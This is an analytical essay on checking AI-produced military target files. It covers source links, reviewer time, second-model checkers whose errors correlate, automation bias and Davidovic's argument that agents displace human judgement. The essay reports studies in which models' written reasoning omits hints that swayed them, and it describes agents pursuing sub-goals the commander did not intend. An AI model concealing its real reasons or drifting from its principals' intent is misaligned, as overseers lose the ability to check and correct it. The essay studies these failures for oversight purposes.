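Secrecy can also prevent a reviewer from checking a claim. Intelligence services keep their most sensitive reports in compartments that only certain people may open, partly because the text of an intercept can reveal how they obtained it. To a reviewer without access, the reference number in claim 5 looks the same whether or not the intercept exists. Somebody with access has to open the intercept and confirm its contents. CSIS reports that Maven includes a tool that sends releasable products to partner networks. A releasable summary may arrive without the material behind it, so allied officers may have this problem more often. The model may also be unable to search some compartments, in which case "no civilian use reported" covers only the reports it could read.

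### Dates and separate evidence

The link for claim 3 would work, but only the survey's date would be useful to the reviewer. That has to be the date somebody last looked at the place, not the date somebody wrote or updated the file.

Language models tend to blur this distinction. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* describes summaries that presented long-standing conditions as new complaints and assigned old test results to the current visit. Worked examples in the prompt made these errors much rarer but did not eliminate them. The study recommends explicit timestamps and links to the original notes. For military systems, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, advise commanders to ask how the data was collected and how often it is updated. A date would have warned a reviewer that the record behind the Minab strike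 was old, but someone would still have needed a recent picture to see the school.

Reports also count as separate evidence only if their sources are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that the building is a workshop before any report arrives, and that an informant is three times as likely to report drone parts if it is one as if it isn't. One report raises the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43 per cent. Two more reports from unconnected and equally reliable informants raise the odds to 27:4, or 87 per cent. If those two reports are copies of the first, the probability stays at 43 per cent, but the reviewer still sees three entries on the screen.

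To tell the two cases apart, the reviewer needs to know who first observed the fact and which later records repeat it. Language models make this harder when staff file their summaries alongside the original reports. Monday's summary of the informant's report can then become a source for Tuesday's, making it look as if other sources support his claim. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, starts from a web standard for recording when one item derives from, revises or invalidates another. For language models, it adds the passages they retrieved, the claims they generated, the reasons they gave for using a tool, and what they stored in memory. With such a record, a reviewer could trace all three entries back to one man and would also see if he had since retracted his report.

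The reviewer also needs the raw data, because only the images can show that a vision model has labelled a water tanker as a launcher.

### Evidence that the file leaves out

Links can't help with claim 4, because they attach only to what the file includes. The reviewer would need a record of which sources the software searched, for which dates, what it found and what the summary left out. It would show that the model had a week of footage and used three nights of it. But the record could be far too long to read, and it would not list anything the software never searched.

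*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes a system that asks a fixed set of questions about a patient with heart failure, instead of requesting a general summary, and links key details to the notes. A targeting staff could reduce omissions in the same way by requiring every file to answer "Who enters this building by day?" The file would then either mention the food queue or show the reviewer a blank where the answer should be. But a fixed list of questions would only catch omissions that somebody had anticipated.

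### Davidovic's argument about agents

Jovana Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that with some systems the human comes in too late for such checks to work. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. She objects to only some military uses of agents, including combining data from many sensors and helping to manage a battle. Given a goal, these agents plan their own steps and keep going until they have met it.

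In her view, the four features that make such agents attractive to armed forces also displace the people who use them. The first, which she calls initiative, is that the agent decides whether it has enough evidence, which sensor to send for more, and when to ask a human. Even if the developers have written a rule about when to ask, a language model interprets that rule.

An agent also interprets the data. If radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures it at 38, the agent can decide that both detected the same vehicle under different conditions. The officer then sees one vehicle on the map and no sign that the readings differed.

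The agent is also goal-oriented. It breaks an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, so it may end up pursuing something the commander did not quite intend. Finally, its memory changes over time. It may rate an area as a low threat, then raise the rating six hours later because new radar data resembles a pattern that came before an ambush. An officer who looks at the same radar data can't easily tell whether the new rating draws on additional information or is a mistake.

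Davidovic concludes that these features transfer two kinds of authority from people to software: the power to make morally and legally important choices, and the right and duty to form the beliefs on which those choices depend. A draft text from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons requires "context-appropriate human judgment and control", but governments and scholars disagree about whether the purpose of human judgement is safety, responsibility, human dignity or stable institutions. As a minimum that would serve any of these purposes, she proposes that human judgement must be a key part of both the ordinary explanation of why a strike happened and its justification. The analysis of the data mostly explains why a force struck one building rather than another, so if an agent did that analysis, human approval does not meet the minimum.

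Davidovic considers three objections. One is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent. She replies that once the agent has set its own sub-goals and built up its own memory, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain a particular strike. Another is that people can monitor the agent as it works. She takes this seriously, but thinks there is so much to follow that only another AI system could do it in real time. The humans would then be judging whether the monitor worked properly, not whether the target was a workshop. She leaves open whether that would be enough.

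The remaining objection is that a human still makes the final decision. She answers with an analogy in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun. The officer leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect in good faith, but the suspect turns out to be innocent. We would explain the wrongful charge by what the officer left out, and hardly at all by the prosecutor's signature.

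Davidovic considers a ban on such agents and rejects it as unrealistic. Armed forces are already investing in them, and she cites the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which plans agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". In a shorter version for the website of BABL AI, where she is chief ethics officer, Davidovic calls a ban the logical implication of her argument, though still an impractical one. She recommends four reforms instead:

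- Governments should stop treating human approval as a central safeguard in places where it can't be effective.
- Developers and armed forces need new ways to test agents, including tests of people and agents working together.
- Agents need technical limits, some of them in parts of the control software that no language model interprets.
- Where human judgement remains, policy should limit how far removed it may be from the outcome, depending on what it is meant to achieve.

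Davidovic's comparison supports a narrower conclusion than the one she draws. It shows that approval is nearly worthless when the reviewer sees only what the agent selected. The prosecutor's judgement counts for little because the prosecutor doesn't know about the video. If she had a list of everything the police had collected, she could ask to see the video, and her failure to ask would help explain the outcome. If a targeting officer orders a new flight, finds the clinic and cancels the strike, that officer is the main reason the building next door is still standing. Whether a reviewer can see more than the agent's selection depends on how the system is built and who controls the sensors.

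The problem in the police officer example can also arise with human analysts. Analysts have always decided what commanders see, and a commander who relied on a careless analyst was no better informed than one who relies on a careless AI agent. Davidovic could reply that with an analyst, a person at least exercised judgement at some point, and the commander could ask the analyst about the video.

### Systems that only retrieve and summarise

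Most of the argument does not apply to the system that wrote the sample file. An officer asked for the file, and the model searched existing documents and wrote five claims. It did not send out drones or set its own goals. It did interpret the informant's report, and it did so poorly, but the words "may have" are still in the report, so a reviewer who reads it can correct the error.

The police comparison applies because the model's output included the lorries but left out the queue for food, much as the officer presented the gun and left out the alibi. A one-page brief written by a model can therefore mislead a commander in the way Davidovic fears, even if no agent was involved.

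The summariser's omission is easier to repair, because the morning footage still exists and a suspicious reviewer can ask for it. If an agent had controlled the drone and decided to watch the yard only at night, nobody would have filmed the queue, and even a complete record of discarded evidence would not include it. To discover the queue, someone would have to send another aircraft in the morning, and their only reason to do so would be that the file covered only nights.

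According to CSIS, one of Maven's tools, Maven Agent Studio, gives users interactive assistants with access to an organisation's information and software. On this description, Maven falls somewhere between a system that only summarises and an agent that directs its own sensors.

### How fused data can improve a review

Before software combined the feeds, footage like the alibi video often sat unwatched on a server. CSIS reports that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and no analyst ever looked at the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. A vision model that scans all the footage and marks people in the yard at breakfast time gives a reviewer a chance to notice the queue, which a small team of humans would probably have missed.

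Combined data also makes it easier to check one source against another. If the old survey, last week's satellite picture and the drone footage all appear on one map, a reviewer who doubts claim 3 can zoom in on the house next door. With separate systems, the reviewer had to walk to another terminal, and people tend not to do that over a small doubt. The risk of counting one informant three times remains, but a system that records the history of its data can reduce it.

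Whether review improves depends on how staffs use the time that software saves. Suppose a target file used to take 100 hours. By Drew Cukor's estimate, 97 of those hours would go to gathering data and 3 to analysis. If software cuts the gathering to 7 hours, the staff could spend the 90 hours saved on checking the file, which would then be far better than anything the old system produced. Or they could write ten files in the same 100 hours, with 3 hours of analysis for each, as before. The public record suggests that staffs are producing more files. CSIS describes the first day's strikes on Iran as a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven.

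### Whether a model's stated reasoning helps

A model's explanation of its answer may leave out something that influenced it. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer is right. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. According to *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models which reason in writing rarely mentioned the hints that had influenced them. The same paper describes a 2026 study by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity. The classifiers could predict whether the model would use the hint before it had written any reasoning, and they were as accurate as a second language model that had read the full reasoning.

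Other results are more mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a study in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. It also cites a study that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, though with only one type of hint. All these tests used puzzles or exam questions, so they don't measure how often a model would conceal its reasons in a target file. They do suggest that a model might call the building a workshop because the analyst called it one in the question, then cite the drone parts as its reason.

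An explanation can still be useful if it points to evidence that the reviewer can check, even if the model did not use that evidence. Contradictions in an explanation can also help the reviewer notice that an answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that people agreed with a wrong answer 83 per cent of the time when its explanation was consistent and 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself.

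The bigger danger is that explanations persuade reviewers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people judged answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three passages retrieved from it, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model. The table's final column is calculated from the published averages.

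| What people saw | Answers accepted | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% |
| Retrieved passages | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 41% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, yet the people who read explanations missed more than half of the errors. They made up for it by almost never rejecting a correct answer. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would find little wrong with such reviewers, even though they are there to catch errors.

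The experiment probably makes explanations look worse than they have to be, because the researchers told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, and told participants that a different AI would check it. Explanations might do less harm if the model were asked to give the evidence on both sides. For answers that were lists or summaries, accuracy was somewhat higher with the full article than with the retrieved passages, though the difference was not statistically significant. A reviewer may be able to check where something happened from three passages but need the whole report to check what a building is for.

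Confidence labels can persuade in a similar way. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, so she didn't need to. Others read a percentage as the chance the answer was right, or as the share of it that was accurate. An officer who sees "90%" beside claim 1 could make any of these mistakes.

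### How much source links help people find errors

Source links help reviewers more than explanations do in most of the experiments, but the gains are modest. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult questions along with a model's answers, half of them wrong. People agreed with 78 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw neither links nor explanations, 68 per cent when they saw only links, and 77 per cent when they saw both. Adding an explanation therefore removed most of the benefit of the links.

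Most participants never opened a link. When people opened one beside a wrong answer, they got the question right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent when they didn't. Those who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The linked pages were also mostly accurate, whereas a link to the three-year-old survey would have supported the error in claim 3.

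More precise links seem to help more. In *Traceable Text* (2024), readers whose summaries linked each phrase to a passage in the source answered questions about the text faster and more accurately, especially when the summary contained hallucinations. A pilot study in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records* found that doctors who relied on source-linked summaries often reviewed records more efficiently and were no less accurate.

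*PaperTrail* (2026) reports less encouraging results from 26 researchers who used a tool that matched each claim in a model's answer with evidence from the source papers. They trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited its text in much the same way. They valued being able to check each claim, but time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface limited how much they did so.

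## How much time a check takes, and whether a second model can do it

The researchers who tested PaperTrail ran short of time over a few scientific papers. A targeting staff may have hundreds of files to get through in a day, and simple division gives the time it can spend on each:

review time per target = reviewers × seconds available / targets

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that American forces hit over 1,000 targets in the Iran war's opening 24 hours (Al-Monitor, 2026). A single reviewer working all 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Twenty reviewers working the full 24 hours would have about 29 minutes of staff time per target, or about 14 minutes if they worked 12-hour shifts with ten on duty at a time.

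### Why 86 seconds is not a review time

Most commentary on the war uses only the first of these results. Dan Summers, writing on the defence website War on the Rocks, says that a thousand strikes in a day leave roughly 86 seconds "per targeting decision". *Първата война с ИИ*, a Bulgarian article on Dnes.bg that relays reporting by The Times of London, gives the same rate as 42 proposed targets an hour.

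The 86 seconds are the average gap between strikes on Iran, which doesn't measure how long people spent checking each target. Several people can review different targets at the same time, and they can start long before the strikes. According to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*, Caine said that the opening attack followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets. An analyst could have spent a week reviewing an air base in 2024 without looking at it again in February 2026.

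But long preparation helps only with facts that stay the same. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike said the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*. Somebody would normally ask at that last stage whether a years-old entry was still true. People could therefore have spent many hours on a target in total but almost none in the month before the missile arrived.

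The number of strikes also doesn't measure reviewers' workload, because they have to look at every proposal, including the ones they reject. The number of rejected proposals in Iran is not public. If a staff rejected one proposal for each one it accepted, its workload would be double an estimate based on strikes. But one file may cover a compound that the military counts as several targets, which would reduce the workload.

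The pace also fell after the first day. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. By 8 April the total had passed 13,000, including more than 4,000 dynamic targets, according to Caine's figures in LatestLY. Months of planning could have covered most of the other 9,000. The review of each dynamic target had to fit between the first sighting and the strike.

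### How many people a full check would need

If a reviewer needs three minutes to open each source and compare it with the claim, checking the 20-claim file from the earlier illustration would take an hour. Checking 1,000 such files would take 1,000 hours. Finishing within a day would require 84 people on 12-hour shifts, with 42 on duty at a time.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other periods. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, compiled the two Israeli rates from the Israeli military's announcements.

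| Campaign | Targets struck per day | Average gap between targets | Staff time per target with 20 on duty | People needed for one hour per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US in Iran, first 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes | 84 |
| US in Iran, after three weeks | 300–500 | 3–5 minutes | 58–96 minutes | 25–42 |
| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days | about 478 | 3 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first 24 hours of the September 2024 campaign | 1,600 | 54 seconds | 18 minutes | 134 |

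Three minutes per claim is an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it. Checking the claims from the first day in Iran would have taken 28 people at one minute per claim and 278 at ten. Three minutes may be more than enough for a grid reference but far too little for an intercept in a compartment that the reviewer needs permission to open. The hour also covers only the check against the source, so a new drone flight over the clinic next door would take extra time.

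Even so, 84 people is a small number for a military in which more than 100,000 people use Maven, although few of those users are trained to read satellite images. The country that attacks first also chooses the day, so it can check its planned targets beforehand. A dozen people working 12-hour days could have gone through all 1,000 files in the week before the war, so a lack of time on 28 February was not what prevented a full check.

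Four thousand dynamic targets over 38 days is about 105 a day, which nine people could check if each target took an hour. But the launcher from the tunnel may be gone in ten minutes, so the check also has to finish quickly. Extra staff can help with this too, since 20 people who take one claim each will finish the file in three minutes, but they can't shorten a 40-minute flight to the building.

### Published times for targeting work

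Nearly all the published times describe how fast a staff can produce something. In past conflicts, staffs needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, including assessing how each target serves the aims of the operation. People involved in the Pentagon's review told the Los Angeles Times that staffs did much of this in several minutes with Maven before the attack on Iran. In a statement quoted by Newcastle University (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools reduce the time some processes take from hours or even days to seconds. He did not say which processes, or whether anyone then checked the results.

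Some of the speed is worth having. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to American cockpits from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A false warning may send a pilot on a needless detour, so it makes sense to send the warning first and check it afterwards, but a target file has to be checked before anyone acts on it.

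The best-known test of Maven is a series of exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which 20 people matched the 2,000-person cell of 2003. The older cell specialised in time-critical targets, according to CSIS, so the comparison is mainly one of speed. At 1,000 targets a day, the formula gives 48 hours of staff time per target for the older cell and 29 minutes for the 20 people. Most of the 2,000 were surely not reviewers, and much of their work was the sort of fetching and copying that software does better. But without error rates, we can't tell whether the other 47 and a half hours included any useful checking.

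NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* describes an even faster goal, "a thousand decisions", in which a staff sorts 1,000 objects into friend and foe within an hour. Twenty people dividing the work would have 72 seconds for each object. That might be enough time to confirm that an object is a tank, but it would not be enough to open the sources behind 20 claims about a building.

There is very little evidence on how long the reviews themselves take. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officers supposedly look at every target before a strike order goes out, while *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the degree of human oversight in Iran as unclear. The best-known claim about review time comes from an Israeli source, who gave a figure of 20 seconds for each person marked by Lavender, but it concerns a different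 army and a different kind of target. Former officials who spoke to O'Connor (2026) for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* thought that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the humans behind them may have been unable to keep up. This is plausible, but it is based on their impressions rather than on measured review times.

### Whether checking uses up the time that AI saves

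Software that produces results faster saves no time overall if checking them takes longer than the time it saved. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) make this argument about nuclear early warning in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and supporters of AI hope that software which recognises a launch sooner will leave leaders more of that time to think.

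The paper gives three reasons why checking a system's report of a launch may take as much time as the software saved, or more. First, a system with an excellent test record can still, on rare occasions, report a launch that never happened. One such report could start a nuclear war, so somebody has to probe every report. Second, the system may make mistakes that no human observer would make, as experiments with deliberately altered inputs have shown, so human experience is a poor guide to when it will fail. Third, leaders may need to know what a report is based on to judge whether it is true, and the workings of such systems are often opaque.

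How far the argument applies to targeting depends on how long the work took before software did it. Software can save only minutes on a nuclear warning, whereas a target file may have taken an analyst days. If software saves 90 hours of gathering, as in the earlier example, an hour spent opening 20 sources uses little more than 1 per cent of the time saved. Checking the file against the world takes about as long whether a person or a model wrote it, so it hardly affects the comparison.

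Amoroso and his co-authors also have a point about conventional strikes when it comes to checking for omissions. To find out what the model left out of a week of drone footage, a reviewer has to go through the footage, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Summers, who favours more AI in targeting, accepts that questioning the machine can use up the time it saves.

Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish between inherent and induced scarcity of time. In nuclear warning, the missile's flight time sets the limit, and nobody can extend it. In Gaza, by the account of anonymous Israeli sources, the limit came from superiors who judged staff by the number of targets they produced. On the first day in Iran, the scarcity looks mostly induced. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, which explains why the strikes had to be close together but not why the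 reviews did. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many high-value targets as possible. If so, little of the time the systems save would go to checking.

### What a second model could save

If there are too few people to check a model's work, or they are too slow, a second model could check it. Palantir has since added such a function to Maven, according to the Los Angeles Times.

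A set of 1,000 files like those in the earlier illustration, with 20 claims each, contains 20,000 claims. If 2 per cent are false, that is 400 false claims. If the second model catches 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the true claims, it flags 320 false claims and 980 true ones. Although about three in four flags are false alarms, checking only the 1,300 flagged claims, at three minutes each, takes 65 hours instead of 1,000, and needs six people instead of 84.

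The other 80 false claims go through unflagged. If one in ten is material, as before, eight of them are errors that should have stopped or changed a strike, compared with 40 without any check.

Another model could look for those 80. How many it finds depends on whether it overlooks the same things:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors that each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical misses. With m at 20 per cent and no correlation, both checkers miss 4 per cent of the 400 false claims, or 16. With a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 13.6 per cent, or 54 claims. The second checker therefore finds 64 of the 80 errors the first one missed if there is no correlation, but only 26 if the correlation is 0.6. A commander who knew only that two models had approved the file,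 and that each catches 80 per cent of errors, could not tell which case applied.

The same problem can arise between the writer and its first checker. If a model wrote a false claim because it misreads a certain kind of document, a checker that misreads it the same way will approve the claim.

Part of the correlation comes from the evidence the models share. In the sample file, every model that reads the three-year-old survey will conclude that no civilians live near the building, so r is 1 for that error however different the models are. A second model has an advantage over a human reviewer in catching the missing food queue if it receives the whole week of footage, because a human can get bored watching it.

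An ordinary program can catch the invented intercept without a second language model, by looking up the reference number and reporting that no such record exists. It can also compare every digit of the coordinates with the database. The program has no military knowledge, but it works differently from a language model, so its misses should have little to do with the model's.

### How often models make the same mistakes

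The Pentagon now has several suppliers, so it could buy the second model from a different company, which might reduce the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistake. One collection covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models, which mostly answered questions with ten options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

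This matters for checking because a person can look into a disagreement between two models even when both are wrong, but a checker that gives the same wrong answer as the first model confirms the error. Kim and his co-authors found this effect when they used one model to mark the answers of others. Each marker scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

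Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when different companies had built them. One model from Google and one from a firm called Writer chose the same option on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the study reports no known public connection between them. The models in the study are older than those in use today. If the trend with accuracy has continued, today's models share more errors.

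Taking a vote among several models doesn't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. For a targeting staff, this is an argument against letting the majority decide. If a single dissenting model were enough to send a claim to a human, the human would see nearly all the errors, but also a great many correct claims, since 15 models will seldom all agree.

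Asking one model repeatedly is easier, but its answers can agree and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers from the same model to each question. For 77 per cent of the science questions, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and for nearly half of those questions the agreed answer was wrong. Repeating a question can reveal random errors, but not errors that the model makes consistently.

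The results in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) are more encouraging. Four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 science questions and on none of 530 in mathematics. After a closer look, the paper counts four of the six as genuine shared errors, in which the models all applied the same convention or rule of thumb where it did not belong. Models could easily make similar errors in intelligence work, such as reading the date on a database entry as the date when somebody last saw the building. The low rates also exclude errors that arise when all the models see the same incomplete file, because exam questions come with everything needed to answer them.

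Disagreement between two models can also help flag wrong answers, though how well it works depends on the pair. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) scores such signals on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. For small models, one of its measures scored from 0.59 to 0.88. This measure was a better guide than the answering model's own uncertainty when Mistral-7B checked OLMo-7B, but a worse one when Llama-3-8B checked Qwen-7B. A military that wants to rely on a second model would have to test its chosen pair on its own kind of documents.

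### Checking claims against fixed evidence

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to checking a target file. Models received 300 real-world claims, each with a packet of evidence that mixed relevant passages with passages about other claims. They had to decide whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was conflicting or was insufficient.

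They also built a more elaborate procedure called a Tribunal. Two models put forward quotations for and against the claim, and a program confirms that the quotations exist. An auditor, which is another call to a model, then judges what each quotation shows without being told what it is supposed to prove. Finally, a program derives a verdict or returns none. A verdict from the Tribunal can replace the first model's verdict.

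| Procedure | Right verdicts out of 300 | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen model alone | 186 | 46 |
| Larger Qwen model alone | 156 | 123 |
| Small model asked five times, majority verdict | 196 | 192 |
| Small model, with a Tribunal of small models able to replace its verdict | 195 | 157 |
| Larger model, with the Tribunal that helped it most | 186 | 259 |

A second stage raised the share of right verdicts by 3 to 10 percentage points, depending on the combination. But it also overturned four or five in every hundred verdicts that the first model had got right. The small model gained as much from reading the evidence five times in different orders, so random slips seem to have caused errors as often as a lack of scrutiny did.

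Using an auditor from another model family did not make the judgements more independent, although the team had expected it to. The team measured how much two models' errors overlap, on a scale where 0 is the overlap their accuracy alone would predict and 1 means they err on exactly the same claims. The larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma scored 0.78, while the two Qwen models of different sizes scored 0.52. If missed errors in target files overlapped as much as these verdicts do, the invented correlation of 0.6 would be near the middle of that range. At 0.78, two checkers that each miss 20 per cent of errors would both miss 16.5 per cent, so the second would add very little.

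The test setup may explain some of this. The models were small by current standards and ran with their reasoning switched off, and the researchers had developed the instructions on the small one. The larger models did worse mostly because they declined to decide. In one case, the larger Qwen refused to confirm that two named men had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, because the passage described the crime and the prison sentence but didn't name the men. The benchmark counts this as a mistake, but the same caution would be right in a targeting staff, since a report about two unnamed men in a yard doesn't establish who they were.

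On one machine, the elaborate checks in the table took about as long as a person might, assuming a human check takes three minutes. Automated checks would be slower than the word "automated" suggests, but this would not be a serious obstacle, because a military can buy more machines more easily than it can train analysts.

### An AI red team, and who checks it

In War on the Rocks, Summers goes further than a second reading and proposes that AI act as a "live red team", attacking its own side's plans as a human red team would. It would test every recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while the staff worked on it. It could also bring up relevant precedents and warn of objections from allies. Summers accepts that opaque models, excessive trust in machines and software that narrows a commander's options are real difficulties, but he wants the design to address them. He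 argues that existing review can't keep pace with targeting at this speed and will be lost unless militaries redesign it.

His proposal works well for a problem slightly different from factual error. His main example is a commander whom intelligence has already positively identified, in a compound near an important cultural site, while the man is in secret talks about a ceasefire. The red team would point out what a strike would do to the talks, but that would not help if the man in the compound were somebody else. To find factual errors, the red team would instead have to assume that the file is wrong and search for evidence to prove it. For claim 3, it would look for signs of civilians near the building in sources more recent than the survey.

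The Tribunal experiment gives a reason for caution even then. Two of its models looked for evidence, one of them specifically to challenge. Changing these models made little difference to the verdicts, which depended mostly on the auditor. When Pavlíček and colleagues brought in a challenger from a third family, 95 per cent of the hearings ended as they had with the same auditor and no such challenger. A red team can produce excellent objections, but the value of the exercise depends on how well somebody judges them.

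If another model decides, it can repeat the first model's errors. In one test, the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the remaining passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Two models quoted that passage as a refutation, the program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and the auditor approved the verdict. The error passed every stage because the claim and the passage shared a number. The same error might occur in a target file if a genuine intercept about building 14 in one town were used as evidence against building 14 in another.

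If a human decides instead, the review takes human time again, but the human does not have to repeat every check. In the example with 20,000 claims, a person could concentrate on the 1,300 that the model flagged. But 80 of the 18,700 unflagged claims are false, and these could go unnoticed. A reviewer using spot checks would have to examine about 234 unflagged claims on average to find one error, which would take nearly 12 hours at three minutes each.

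Planting errors would be more efficient. Before the real work begins, a staff could add 100 false claims to practice files and count how many the checker flags. It could give the same files to a second checker and see whether the two miss the same claims. This would measure the correlation between their errors instead of assuming it. The staff should also allow the checker to raise doubts but not to remove them or edit files. A second stage of checking sometimes overturns correct verdicts, so a checker that could edit files might delete a true statement that a family lives next door.

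Planted errors test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. Staff who knew to plant an outdated survey, for example, would probably have thought to ask for a new picture of the building anyway.

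## What people do when the machine is wrong

A second model can flag a doubtful claim, but a person still has to decide whether to believe the flag. They may follow a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or reject the advice when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion.

Armed forces had trouble with both too little and too much trust in machines long before language models. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. In 2003 failures in the automatic tracking and identification of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile, helped cause two accidents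 that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. No general rule about trust would have covered both cases, because trusting Aegis would have saved the airliner, while more doubt might have prevented the Patriot accidents.

Researchers also distinguish between errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer who approves a strike because of the invented intercept in the sample file makes an error of commission. A reviewer who never asks about the morning footage, because nothing in the file prompts them to, makes an error of omission. Nearly all the experiments measure errors of commission, which are easier to set up in a laboratory.

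### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) presented a hard memory task as a drone war. In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw eight grey pictures, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Participants learned from the robot's introduction that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right.

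| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants deferred to the robot in most disagreements, and the online group ended up doing worse than chance. Random advice can have this effect on people who are usually right, and the more accurate they are, the more harm it can do. If a person is right 65 per cent of the time and the robot contradicts them at random, the robot is wrong in 65 per cent of the disagreements, so someone who always deferred would be right in only 35 per cent of them.

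It is less clear that this was automation bias as defined here, because the participants had glimpsed each picture only once and so had little evidence to weigh against the robot's answer. In the laboratory, people who changed their answers had initially been 49 per cent confident in them on average, compared with 66 per cent for those who kept theirs. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Someone who is half sure and thinks the robot is better at the task acts sensibly by deferring to it. The participants' mistake was to overrate the robot, and they received no feedback on their answers that could have corrected it.

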